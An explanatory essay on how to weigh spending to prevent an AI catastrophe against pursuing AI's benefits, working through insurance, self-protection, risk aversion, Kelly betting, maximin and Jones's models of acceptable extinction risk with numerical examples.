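# Dividing effort between preventing an AI catastrophe and pursuing AI's benefits: hedging and portfolio arguments

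## What do "hedge", "insurance" and "portfolio" mean when the loss is an AI catastrophe?

Hedging and portfolio arguments about AI concern how to divide limited resources between making a catastrophe from advanced AI less likely or less severe and gaining AI's benefits. Their vocabulary comes from insurance, investment and cost-benefit analysis. People who want more caution often describe safety research as insurance, and people who want more speed reply that insurance requires giving something up. These terms only partly fit AI, because a financial payout requires someone to be left to collect it, and an AI catastrophe could leave no one.

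Governments, AI developers, philanthropic funders and individuals all face the choice, but they have different resources to divide. A government has tax money, and its rules on testing and release also affect how long it takes before a more able model comes into use. A developer divides staff and compute (the processing power that trains and runs models) between capability research, which makes models more able, and work that makes them safer. A funder has grants to divide, and an individual has a career and perhaps some savings.

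Time is the resource people fight over most openly. In October 2023 Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked AI researchers which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity. About 35 percent chose a slower pace, 27 percent the current one and 39 percent a faster one. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. (The questions differ, so the two results do not measure a change of mind.)

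The benefits at stake include higher incomes, new medicines and longer lives. The economist Charles Jones, whose models Stanford GSB (2024) described, thinks growth of 10 percent a year would be as good in practice as the limitless growth some people imagine. At that rate, incomes double in a little over seven years. Jones also described two worst cases to Gilson (2026). In one, AI gives someone the power to kill everyone, for instance with an engineered virus. In the other, a superintelligent AI itself wipes out humanity, perhaps without malice. Either would be an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of nearly all the value the future could have had. Many AI disasters would be far less severe, and what a hedge can do depends heavily on that difference.

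### Hedging a loss and preventing it

A hedge is a position that someone takes because it pays off if the outcome they fear occurs, at some cost if it doesn't. For example, a translator might buy shares in AI companies because they expect AI to take their work. Market insurance is a hedge sold by an insurer. The customer pays a premium whatever happens, and the insurer pays out if the loss occurs. A hospital might buy insurance against harm to patients caused by a diagnostic model's errors.

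People also manage risks without an insurer, and *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972) distinguishes two ways they do it. Self-protection is spending that lowers the probability of a loss. Sound wiring makes a house fire less likely, and an AI developer can lower the risk of catastrophe by testing whether a model can help design a virus and holding it back until the safeguards work. Self-insurance is spending that reduces the size of a loss if it happens. Sprinklers limit the damage from a fire, and an electricity company can keep staff who are able to run the grid by hand so that an AI-driven attack on its computers does less damage.

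Market insurance and self-insurance both give up something in the good outcome to have more in the bad one. Self-protection makes the bad outcome less likely but leaves you with no more if it happens. If a homeowner pays for safer wiring and the house burns down anyway, the money spent on the wiring is lost too. Most AI safety research is self-protection, so calling it insurance is a mistake. Most of the public spending considered in Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, is also self-protection.

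Market insurance and self-protection, which means reducing the probability of the loss, can also work against each other. Let *p* be that probability. At an actuarially fair price, where the insurer breaks even on average, a customer gives up *p*/(1 − *p*) in the good outcome for each unit gained in the bad one. That is about 0.11 at a 10 percent risk and about 0.087 at 8 percent. So a customer who reduces the risk gets cheaper cover if the insurer can see the effort. If the insurer can't see it, the price doesn't change and moral hazard arises. In the passage that Healthcare Economist quotes, Ehrlich and Becker explain that market insurance then usually discourages self-protection, because it narrows the gap between incomes in the good and bad outcomes.

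MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists mandatory insurance and liability among the rules that could improve developers' incentives. But if no outsider can inspect a developer's safety work, mandatory insurance might worsen that developer's incentives.

A portfolio is the set of things someone puts resources into and the share each one gets. Diversification means spreading those resources over options that do not all fail together. A funder who pays for both research into the inner workings of models and security against their theft has diversified, because a failure of the research would not make the security much more likely to fail. Funding three teams that all depend on the same kind of human feedback is much less diversified, because a flaw in that feedback could make all three fail.

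The right size for each share depends on its marginal return, which is the good that one more unit of money, compute or time would do there. A laboratory's first security engineer may stop the easy thefts, while the fiftieth adds much less. Work on an enormous problem can still have a low marginal return if nobody knows what to do about it or others already do most of what is possible.

### Nobody collects after extinction

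Life insurance works because the policyholder's family outlives the policyholder. After human extinction there is no family, no insurer and nothing to buy. A hedge against extinction therefore costs money in every world where people survive and returns nothing if they go extinct. Self-insurance fails for the same reason, so the remaining option is to lower the probability of extinction.

A January essay from Imagining the Digital Future (2026) makes this point most strongly: "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". Its author wants an international ban on developing more powerful AI systems, and expects other measures to leave the risk too high.

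The quoted sentence is true, but resilience may still help prevent extinction. Some disasters would cause extinction only in stages, and stored food or spare vaccine capacity might stop one of them partway. The same preparations are then self-insurance against a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity and self-protection against one that would otherwise kill everybody. They would help more against an engineered virus than against an AI that kept searching for survivors.

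An existential catastrophe could also leave people alive but permanently without control over their future. They might still be owed a payout, but its value would depend on whether whoever held power chose to honour contracts and property, so it would be a poor hedge.

Hedges do pay out, within limits, in catastrophes that people survive with their institutions more or less intact. An insurer can normally pay one customer's claim from the premiums of many others who had no loss that year, but a worldwide disaster brings all the claims at once. A payout can also change who gets the remaining food and medicine, but it doesn't produce more. One country can buy insurance from another, but the world as a whole has no outside party to buy it from, so it must rely on self-insurance and self-protection.

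### One unit out of a hundred

Suppose the world is worth 100 if AI goes well and 0 if there is a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent. The expected value, the average of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is 0.9 × 100 = 90.

Now suppose the world spends 1 unit on self-protection, so that a good outcome is worth 99. If the spending cuts the chance of catastrophe to 8 percent, it is worthwhile, because expected value rises to 0.92 × 99 = 91.08. If it cuts the chance only to 9.5 percent, it is not worthwhile, because expected value falls to 0.905 × 99, or about 89.6.

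No dislike of risk went into this. Someone who cares only about averages, and would as happily take a 90 percent chance of 100 as a certain 90, should still make the first purchase. (Risk aversion can change how much to spend, but the case for spending does not wait on it.)

The break-even point lies between the two cuts. If *V* is the value of a good outcome, *c* the cost and *d* the cut in probability, the spending pays when

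(1 − *p* + *d*)(*V* − *c*) > (1 − *p*)*V*, that is, when *d* > (1 − *p*)*c*/(*V* − *c*).

With the numbers above, *d* must exceed 0.9/99, or about 0.91 percentage points. One unit is one percent of everything the world would be worth. Spending a hundredth of a unit would need to buy a cut of only about 0.009 percentage points.

The same arithmetic shows why the decision to spend another unit should depend on its marginal return. Suppose the first unit has cut the risk to 8 percent and a second would cut it to 7.5 percent. Expected value with two units would be 0.925 × 98 = 90.65, which is better than spending nothing but worse than stopping at one unit. The total benefit of the two-unit programme therefore doesn't justify the second unit.

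The table below shows how extinction affects the other tools by comparing it, as a catastrophe that leaves 0, with a milder one that leaves 20. Each option costs the buyer 1 unit in every outcome. The insurance is fairly priced and pays 10 after a catastrophe. The self-insurance raises what the milder catastrophe leaves from 20 to 35, before subtracting its cost. The insurance row makes sense only for a single country or firm whose own prospects match these numbers.

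| Use of 1 unit | Expected value if catastrophe leaves 0 and nobody to collect | Expected value if catastrophe leaves 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No spending | 90.0 | 92.0 |
| Self-protection (risk falls from 10% to 8%) | 91.1 | 92.6 |
| Fair market insurance | 89.1 | 92.0 |
| Self-insurance | 89.1 | 92.5 |

Fair insurance doesn't change the average when the catastrophe is survivable, so a buyer needs another reason to want it. Usually the reason is that a unit of wealth matters more to people who have just lost most of what they had. Against extinction, fair insurance is a loss of 0.9. Self-insurance is a good purchase in the survivable case but equally useless against extinction.

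### How likely do experts think a catastrophe is?

Survey medians for the worst outcomes range from under 1 percent to 10 percent. In October 2023 Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the probability that advanced AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment; the median was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. They also cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38 percent among superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and 3 percent among AI experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a panel's forecasts, made in May and June 2026, for an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of people within five years. The median expert put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress to 2030 is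 slow and 10 percent if it is rapid.

Individual answers vary much more. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, said in September 2026 that a 10 percent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate. He also said that nobody knows how to estimate it. A Swedish newspaper asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, was before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors answered 60 to 80 percent, some respondents called the risk low, and others thought too little was known to give a figure.

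Estimates of the chance of catastrophe are higher when the threshold for catastrophe is lower. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. On average, the experts gave a 21.5 percent chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if nobody added new safeguards. Harm counted as catastrophic if, for example, it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. People survive catastrophes of that kind and hedges still work in them, so it would be a serious mistake to use 21.5 percent as the chance of ending at 0 in the example above.

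Some researchers object to asking for probabilities at all. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the framing of the extinction questions. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, argue that such questions hide how uncertain and divided researchers are. They surveyed more than 4,000 researchers in June and July 2024 and asked what one thing about AI worried them most. Only 3 percent named existential risk, and about 87 percent thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

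AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey, replies in its *FAQ* that four different wordings gave similar medians. This is a fair answer to the charge that one loaded question produced the result, but it doesn't show that the respondents forecast well. The 3 percent and 5 percent figures don't contradict each other, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry most about fraud or lost jobs.

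In the 100-unit example, the range of risk from 0.38 to 10 percent matters mainly because prevention cannot remove more risk than exists. At 0.38 percent, doing nothing is worth 99.62, while moving one unit to prevention leaves at most 99, even if it eliminates the risk. At 3 percent, that unit must remove about a third of the risk to break even, and at 10 percent, about an eleventh.

The calculation also needs an estimate of how much the risk would fall, and the surveys offer very little on this. The closest is from Saeri and colleagues, whose experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a 10 percent or higher chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if no new safeguards were added. With "pragmatic" measures, five stayed above 10 percent. The experts did not say what those measures would cost.

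## Why would anyone give up expected benefits to make a catastrophe less likely?

In the 100-unit example, spending one unit to cut the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 9.5 percent lowers expected value by about 0.4. Anyone who would still spend the unit needs a reason that expected value doesn't capture. Economists and philosophers have proposed several, but some turn out to be expected-value arguments. Risk aversion, usually cited in favour of caution, can also count against prevention.

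### Income means less to people who already have plenty

The most familiar reason is that a gain does less good to people who are already rich. Economists often write this as

*u*(*c*) = *c*^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ),

where *c* is consumption, *u* is utility (how much good the consumption does) and γ is relative risk aversion, a number for how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. At γ = 0 every dollar counts the same. At γ = 1 the formula gives way to the logarithm of *c*. At γ = 2, doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of their next dollar to a quarter.

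Suppose the 100 units are income and γ is 0.5, so that utility rises with the square root of income. The half-point cut is now worth giving up one unit, because 0.905 × √99 is about 9.005, which is more than 0.9 × √100 = 9. The break-even cut falls from 0.91 percentage points to about 0.45.

When γ is 1 or more, utility falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero, so the formula needs a finite value for death. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) derives one from the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. He sets this amount at very roughly 100 times a person's consumption and γ at 2. If death has a utility of 0 and today's consumption is 1, the utility of consumption *c* is 101 − 1/*c*. Utility is then 100 today, 100.9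 at ten times today's consumption, and never more than 101.

A society with these values should refuse a tenfold rise in income if it brings more than about a 0.9 percent risk of extinction. No income, however large, would justify a risk of 1 percent. Someone who valued every dollar equally, and counted death simply as zero consumption, would accept a risk of up to 90 percent for the same tenfold rise. (Growth models of AI risk use this formula too, and γ has a large effect on their answers.)

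This is a good reason for caution if AI's benefits are higher incomes, but a weaker one if they are longer lives, because a person's second eighty years might be worth as much to them as the first. The argument also still relies on maximising expected value, but of utility instead of income. If the 100 units already measured how well people's lives go, the half-point cut would still not be worth the benefits given up for it.

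### Staking everything on a favourable coin

Repeated bets seem to provide another kind of reason, because the strategy with the highest average payoff can ruin almost everyone who follows it. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) gave $25 each to 61 people, mostly economics and finance students and young finance professionals, and let them bet for half an hour on a simulated coin. The players knew that the coin came up heads 60 percent of the time, but 28 percent of them went bust, and 18 of the 61 bet everything on a single flip.

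In the 1950s John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out a better strategy, which is to bet the fraction of wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run. If a player bets a fraction *f* of their wealth on heads at even odds, the average growth rate per round is 0.6 ln(1 + *f*) + 0.4 ln(1 − *f*), which is highest at *f* = 0.2. More generally, the Kelly stake at even odds is 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the chance of winning.

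The table shows ten rounds for a player who starts with 1.

| Stake each round | Average final wealth | Median final wealth | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.22 | 1.16 | 0 |
| 20% (Kelly) | 1.48 | 1.22 | 0 |
| 40% | 2.16 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 100% | 6.19 | 0 | 99.4% |

Staking everything has by far the highest average outcome, but all of that average comes from the 0.6 percent chance of winning ten times in a row and ending with 1,024 times the starting sum. *On Kelly Betting* (2017) points out that any edge, however slight, makes the largest permitted bet best on average, while the Kelly stake shrinks with the edge. For a coin that wins 51 percent of the time, the Kelly stake is 2 percent of wealth.

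Near-certain ruin shows that maximising average wealth is a mistake only to someone who already cares about something other than average wealth. The Kelly rule maximises the average logarithm of wealth, which is the utility formula with γ = 1. Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2025) recount the old dispute over this rule in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*. Kelly advised planning for the typical mixture of good and bad rounds, because the mixture over a long run will almost certainly be close to it. The economist Paul Samuelson replied that very rare mixtures can still matter most to someone who maximises expected utility, because so much is at stake in them.

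Eden and colleagues prove a general version of Samuelson's point. Over a long enough horizon, one or two untypical mixtures of outcomes dominate the decision. These are unusually lucky if the person deciding is moderately risk-averse, and unusually unlucky if they are more risk-averse. So the Kelly argument is not independent of the argument from diminishing gains.

A single irreversible decision about AI is only partly like the coin bet. Betting everything on the coin once carries a 40 percent chance of losing it all, and that chance reaches 99.4 percent only after ten bets. The risk from AI would accumulate in the same way if each generation of more capable models is a new bet, but not if humanity makes just one decision about whether to build. Ten generations with a 1 percent risk each would carry a 9.6 percent chance of catastrophe overall. Someone who maximises expected value over the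 whole series would also take that 9.6 percent into account.

The Kelly bettor can also stake only a fifth of their money, but an AI developer may have no way to take only part of the risk. Releasing a model to a few users first helps with failures that show up on a small scale, but not if even a small release could let a model escape human control. If the only choice is to stake everything or nothing, a Kelly bettor refuses every bet with any chance of ruin, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Taken literally, that would rule out an AI with a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing everyone, no matter what diseases it could cure.

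The coin game also has no limit on what a player can win. If nothing could be worth more than eight times the starting sum, a player who cared only about the average would stop after three wins, since a fourth bet could lose everything and gain nothing. Similarly, if there is a limit to how good the future can be, someone maximizing expected value would eventually stop betting it.

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, take the argument from ruin much further. If a one-in-ten-thousand risk of ruin looks reasonable once, it looks reasonable again, but after about 7,000 exposures ruin is more likely than not. They also argue that permanent harm is infinite, so any chance of it outweighs every finite gain and cost-benefit analysis no longer applies. They apply this reasoning only to harm that is irreversible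 and can spread through the whole system. They would therefore severely limit genetically modified crops but treat nuclear energy as an ordinary risk.

The risks do accumulate, but they make catastrophe certain only if they don't shrink fast enough. If the first generation of models carried a 1 percent risk and each later generation carried half the risk of the one before, the total would never exceed 2 percent.

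Treating extinction as an infinite harm causes a worse problem. If every available policy leaves some chance of extinction, every policy has an infinite expected loss, so expected loss can't be used to choose between them. Taleb and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that natural risks are practically zero, since life on Earth has survived billions of years of them. But that record doesn't cover nuclear war or engineered pandemics. An AI that prevented an engineered pandemic that would have caused extinction would also prevent an infinite harm, so their argument is wrong to assume that the gains are "necessarily finite".

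Treating ruin as inevitable can weaken the motive to prevent it. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that extinction risk makes societies more impatient, and so less willing to invest in lowering that risk. At a constant risk of 1 percent a year, humanity can expect about 100 more years, while at 10 percent it can expect about 10. Surviving this year is therefore worth about a tenth as much in the more dangerous world.

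### Planning for the worst case

Some people would ignore probabilities and use the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, considers this rule for regulators and uses AI as one of his examples. Knightian uncertainty means that regulators know what could happen but can't say how likely each outcome is.

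The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whom Sunstein quotes, illustrates the rule with a choice between two options. The first leads to either $100 or being shot, and the second to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people would choose the second if they had no idea of the odds. Some would switch to the first if they knew it had a 99.99999 percent chance of paying $100.

John Rawls, on whom Gardiner draws, thought the rule reasonable when the chooser can't assign probabilities to the outcomes, cares little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the other options. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic.

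Extinction is plainly an outcome that people could hardly accept. The case for applying maximin to AI is weakest on the condition that people care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. Someone with an incurable disease cares a great deal about what AI might add, and so do people in poor countries who hope to grow rich.

It is more debatable whether anyone can assign probabilities. The forecasts range from well under 1 percent to 80 percent, which might mean that nobody knows. But Sunstein points out that knowing a range can be enough to settle a decision. If regulators were sure that a rule giving up one unit of benefit in a hundred would cut a 10 percent risk by between 1 and 5 percentage points, they could adopt it without knowing the exact reduction, because the rule breaks even at a reduction of 0.91 points.

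Sunstein sees serious problems with maximin when removing the worst case imposes large costs, creates uncertain risks of its own, or eliminates large benefits, including what he calls miracles. Halting AI could do all three. For example, a halt might leave the world without a defence against a future pandemic. Extinction would then be a possible outcome of both halting and continuing, and maximin alone would give no reason to prefer either.

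Sunstein's essay *Maximin* lists four conditions under which eliminating the worst case is attractive. In two of them, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already recommend it, because the outcome is very bad and fairly likely, or unlikely but bad enough to dominate the average. The other two are Knightian uncertainty and fat tails, where very bad outcomes are more likely than usual. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2006) similarly argues for precautions against worst cases partly because people underrate the expected value of catastrophic losses and politicians delay costly precautions whose benefits arrive late. Both are good reasons to apply expected value properly, judging by how governments treat slow dangers.

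*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that because scientists haven't settled how dangerous AI is, international law could in theory require precautionary regulation to address the threat to humanity. This is a sensible answer to people who treat a lack of proof that AI is dangerous as proof that it is safe, but it doesn't establish how much benefit a regulator should give up.

### Can a tiny chance of disaster dominate everything else?

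The most technical argument for caution is the dismal theorem, which relies on fat tails. Weitzman developed it for climate change, though he also lists "runaway computer systems" among other possible catastrophes. Suppose future consumption follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, but people can only estimate the curve's width from a limited number of observations. A forecast that accounts for this uncertainty has fatter tails than the bell curve. The probability of a disaster then falls only as a power of its size, while the value to survivors of one more unit of consumption grows exponentially with the disaster's size.

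In Weitzman's model, as disasters get worse, the value of an extra unit of consumption rises exponentially, faster than the probability of the disaster falls. The sum of probability times value over all possible disasters is therefore infinite, which implies that society should give up almost anything today for one guaranteed unit of consumption in the future. More data make the worst disasters look less likely, but never enough to make the sum finite.

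He doesn't take the infinity literally. He makes the answer finite by putting a floor under consumption, tied to the value that people place on avoiding the end of civilisation. The answer then depends heavily on that value, which nobody knows. With the utility figures above, raising it from 100 to 1,000 times consumption lowers the extinction risk worth taking for limitless income from about 1 percent to 0.1 percent.

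In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) challenges the assumptions. If utility fell to minus infinity at zero consumption, the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of its arrival, even at one in 10^20, which nobody would accept. Fat tails alone also don't produce the infinity. In his simplified version, the probability density of very low consumption is proportional to *c*^*k*, where a smaller *k* means a fatter tail, and the infinity appears only if relative risk aversion is at least 1 + *k*.

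Nordhaus estimated *k* from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and got about 4.2 for the whole sample of disasters and about 2.4 for the very worst. At *k* = 3, the theorem would require a γ of at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. He adds that the theorem doesn't include policy choices. For example, if the worst asteroids can't be stopped, they shouldn't affect how much anyone spends on stopping asteroids.

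The output data are of little use for judging AI risk because they cover wars and commodity slumps that people survived, often with other countries still able to trade and send aid. Weitzman was less worried about asteroids because astronomers know their orbits and past collision rates, and less worried about modified crops because evolution has already produced countless combinations of genes. Nobody has comparable knowledge about machines more capable than people.

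The objection to infinite losses does apply to AI, where it matters more than the shape of the tail. Extinction is a single outcome with some probability, and on any usable theory it is only finitely bad. The expected loss may be enormous, but the argument for preventing it is then an ordinary expected-value argument. Eden and colleagues show that rare events can dominate long-run decisions even without fat tails, because growth compounds. They also report that the economist Antony Millner considers the utility formula the weakest part of Weitzman's argument.

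### Giving the bad outcome extra weight

A reason that does break with expected value comes from the philosopher Lara Buchak. In her theory, people can have an attitude to risk over and above the diminishing value of gains. They start from the worst outcome and add the possible improvement, weighted by a function *r* of its probability:

value = worst + *r*(*s*) × (best − worst),

where *s* is the chance of the best outcome. If *r*(*s*) = *s*, this is expected value. A cautious person's *r* is lower than *s*, for example *s*².

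With *s*², the world in the opening example is worth 0.9² × 100 = 81. After the purchase that cuts the risk to 9.5 percent, it is worth 0.905² × 99, or about 81.1. The cautious person therefore buys, even if the 100 units measure well-being and so already account for the diminishing value of income. The smallest cut worth one unit is again about 0.45 percentage points, half the cut needed to justify the purchase by expected value.

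The usual objection to giving up expected benefits to make a catastrophe less likely is that people who do so fare worse on average. If they weigh each of thousands of small independent gambles this way, they turn down a great deal of nearly certain profit. This objection is much weaker for a decision about the whole human future, because nobody can repeat that decision many times and average the results. A harder objection to answer is that weighing gambles this way can make someone's preference between two gambles depend on a prize that both offer with the same probability, which many decision theorists regard as irrational.

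According to *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long run future*, Buchak also makes the moral claim that people who choose on behalf of others should by default be highly risk-avoidant, especially when the effects fall mainly on future people. This default is appealing when a developer gambles with strangers' lives, but slowing AI also puts strangers at risk, since some patients would die waiting for an AI-discovered drug and they haven't agreed to the delay. The default therefore supports slowing AI only if extinction, rather than those patients' deaths, counts as the worst outcome.

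### When risk aversion counts against prevention

Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1984) showed in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion* that more cautious people spend more on self-insurance, which reduces the size of a loss, but not always more on self-protection, which lowers only its probability. Crainich, Eeckhoudt and Hammitt explain why in *The Value of Risk Reduction*. Someone who pays for protection and suffers the loss anyway ends up worse off than if they had not paid.

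Suppose a disaster would leave a country with 2 units of wealth out of 100, and spending one unit on protection cuts the risk from 10 to 8 percent. The purchase raises expected wealth from 90.2 to about 91.2, but leaves the country with 1 unit instead of 2 if the disaster comes. At γ = 2, where utility is −1/*c*, expected utility falls from −0.059 to −0.089, so the risk-averse country declines. But according to *Self‐Insurance, Self‐Protection, and Saving*, Jullien and colleagues found in 1999 that more risk aversion leads to more self-protection when the probability of loss is below a threshold that depends on the utility function.

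The reversal disappears if the bad outcome is extinction and nothing is worse. Having spent the unit then makes no difference after the disaster, because nobody is alive. This holds for any utility curve that starts at 0 for extinction and flattens as wealth rises. Suppose the purchase raises the chance of survival from *s* to *s* + *d* and also raises expected wealth. Then 99 must be more than *k* × 100, where *k* = *s*/(*s* + *d*). On a flattening curve, *u*(*k* × 100) is at least *k* × *u*(100), so *u*(99) is more than *k* × *u*(100) and the risk-averse buyer makes the purchase. Dionne and Eeckhoudt's result therefore matters for AI disasters that leave impoverished survivors, but not for extinction.

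But some futures might be worse than extinction. In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, Pettigrew (2022) observes that a long future could contain vast misery as well as vast happiness. Efforts to prevent extinction make both more likely, even if they raise the chance of happiness more. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst outcome can therefore have a reason to prefer extinction.

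For example, suppose a good future is worth 100, extinction 0 and a terrible future −100, and survival leads to the good future 70 percent of the time. The expected value of survival is 40. With Buchak's formula and *r*(*s*) = *s*², it is −100 + 0.49 × 200 = −2, which is worse than extinction. Under this formula, survival is worse than extinction whenever the chance that it leads to a terrible future is above about 29 percent.

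In the published version, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew stays agnostic about what to conclude. Many readers will conclude, probably rightly, that one of the premises is false. A 29 percent chance of a future as bad as the good one is good is very pessimistic, though a more cautious weighting would require a lower chance. The appeal to other people's attitudes to risk is also doubtful. Most future people will exist only if humanity survives, so it is unclear how survival could wrong them by exposing them to a gamble. Any plan to hasten extinction would also kill people alive now.

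A more modest conclusion holds up better: the same weights increase the value of making terrible futures less likely. Cutting their chance from 30 to 25 percent adds 10 to expected value and 14.5 to the risk-weighted sum. A risk-averse altruist therefore has reason to ask whether safety work prevents only extinction or also permanent tyranny and suffering.

People can also be averse to the risk of having achieved nothing. A donor who lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million will almost certainly change nothing, while a donor who pays for malaria nets can be fairly confident of helping someone. Greaves, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *On the desire to make a difference*, argue that this aversion departs from benevolence, which is a wish for the world to be better regardless of who improves it.

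Their main objection is that a donor who is risk-averse about the difference they personally make will sometimes choose a plainly worse prospect for the world. Suppose that without the donor, the world will be worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Project A adds 1 either way, so the world is worth 11 or 1. Project B makes the world worth 1.1 on heads and 11.1 on tails. B is the better prospect for the world, because it offers the same even odds of a high or low value, and each value is 0.1 higher than under A. But the difference B makes is either −8.9 or +11.1, so the risk-averse donor picks A's sure gain of 1.

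Greaves and colleagues also find that donors with such preferences can defeat their own purpose as a group. Suppose 10,000 donors can each either save one life for certain or take an independent 1 percent chance of saving 200. If all choose the certain option, they save 10,000 people. If all gamble, they will save about 20,000, and the chance of saving fewer than 10,000 is far below one in a million.

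Extinction prevention differs because everyone's efforts affect the same event. If 10,000 donors together lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, the group will still probably have changed nothing. Pooling donations removes the risk of making no difference in the case of the 10,000 long shots, but not in this one, so a donor who wants to be sure of making a difference will still avoid extinction prevention. A donor who wants the world to go well should value the one-point cut the same whether it comes from one person or ten thousand.

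## How much extinction risk would faster growth and longer lives justify?

The examples so far were about how much to spend on reducing a given risk. Economists have also asked what chance of extinction would be worth accepting if AI could make everyone far richer. The best-known answer is in Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024). In his lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), he calls this the Oppenheimer question, after the physicist who led the building of the atomic bomb.

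### Running AI until the danger outweighs the growth

Jones imagines a planner who chooses for everyone and maximizes expected utility. The planner can run a powerful AI for any number of years. Each year raises consumption by *g* = 10 percent, compared with the 2 percent a year that the United States has averaged for 150 years. Each year also carries a δ = 1 percent chance that the AI kills everyone. Jones simplifies the algebra by assuming that all the growth and danger arrive at once, and that the survivors' consumption then stays constant forever.

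Whether one more year is worthwhile depends on what people would lose if it went wrong. Let *v* be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption:

*v* = *u*(*c*)/(*u*′(*c*) × *c*),

where *u*′ is the utility of one more unit of consumption. Another year of AI costs δ × *v* and gains *g*, so the planner continues as long as *v* is below *g*/δ, which is 10 here.

Jones puts *v*, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, at about 6 in the United States today. A value of a statistical life of $10 million, spread over the 40 years a 40-year-old has left, comes to $250,000 a year, which is about six times consumption per person of about $40,000. The planner therefore runs the AI until *v* has risen from about 6 to 10.

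How long that takes depends on relative risk aversion, γ, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. As it loses value, they would give up more dollars for another year of life. With log utility (γ = 1), *v* reaches 10 only when consumption is 55 times today's, which takes 40 years and carries a 33 percent risk of extinction. At γ = 2, *v* equals 7*c* − 1, where *c* is consumption relative to today's, so a 57 percent rise in consumption is enough. The planner stops after 4.5 years, having taken a 4 percent risk. At γ = 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, having taken a 2 percent risk.

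The answer is also very sensitive to the hazard. At 2 percent a year, *g*/δ is 5, which is less than 6, so the planner never switches the AI on, even with log utility. Jones says he made up both hazards.

### What longer lives change

His second model finds the largest one-off risk worth taking, without requiring a guess at the hazard. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption grows by 10 percent a year or immediately becomes unlimited. AI may also halve mortality, which raises life expectancy to 200 years. The table gives the highest acceptable risk of extinction in each case.

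| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the mortality | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

The γ = 2 row is easy to work through. Utility in any year is 7 − 1/*c*, so it is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Jones discounts the future, which means that he counts benefits for less the later they arrive. Added up this way, the future is worth 325 without AI and about 342 with 10 percent growth. A gamble on 342 is better than a certain 325 only if the risk is below 4.9 percent. Unlimited consumption raises the prize only to 350. (The limit in the Weitzman example was lower, about 1 percent, because that example set a whole lifetime against a single year's extra consumption.)

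Halving mortality raises the prize to 458, because more people are alive to enjoy each future year. Longer lives would justify a risk of about 26 percent even if growth stayed at 2 percent. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra income does, and they are measured in the same units as extinction risk. Someone who cares only about their own survival is indifferent between dying of cancer and being killed by AI, so a lower risk of one can offset a higher risk of the other.

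When γ is 1 or less, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for unlimited consumption. Jones finds this result unappealing, and it is a good reason to focus on the lower rows. In those rows, AI researchers' median estimates of extinction risk, 5 to 10 percent, are higher than faster growth would justify but well below what longer lives would justify. People who accept this framework should therefore debate AI's medical benefits more than its effect on growth.

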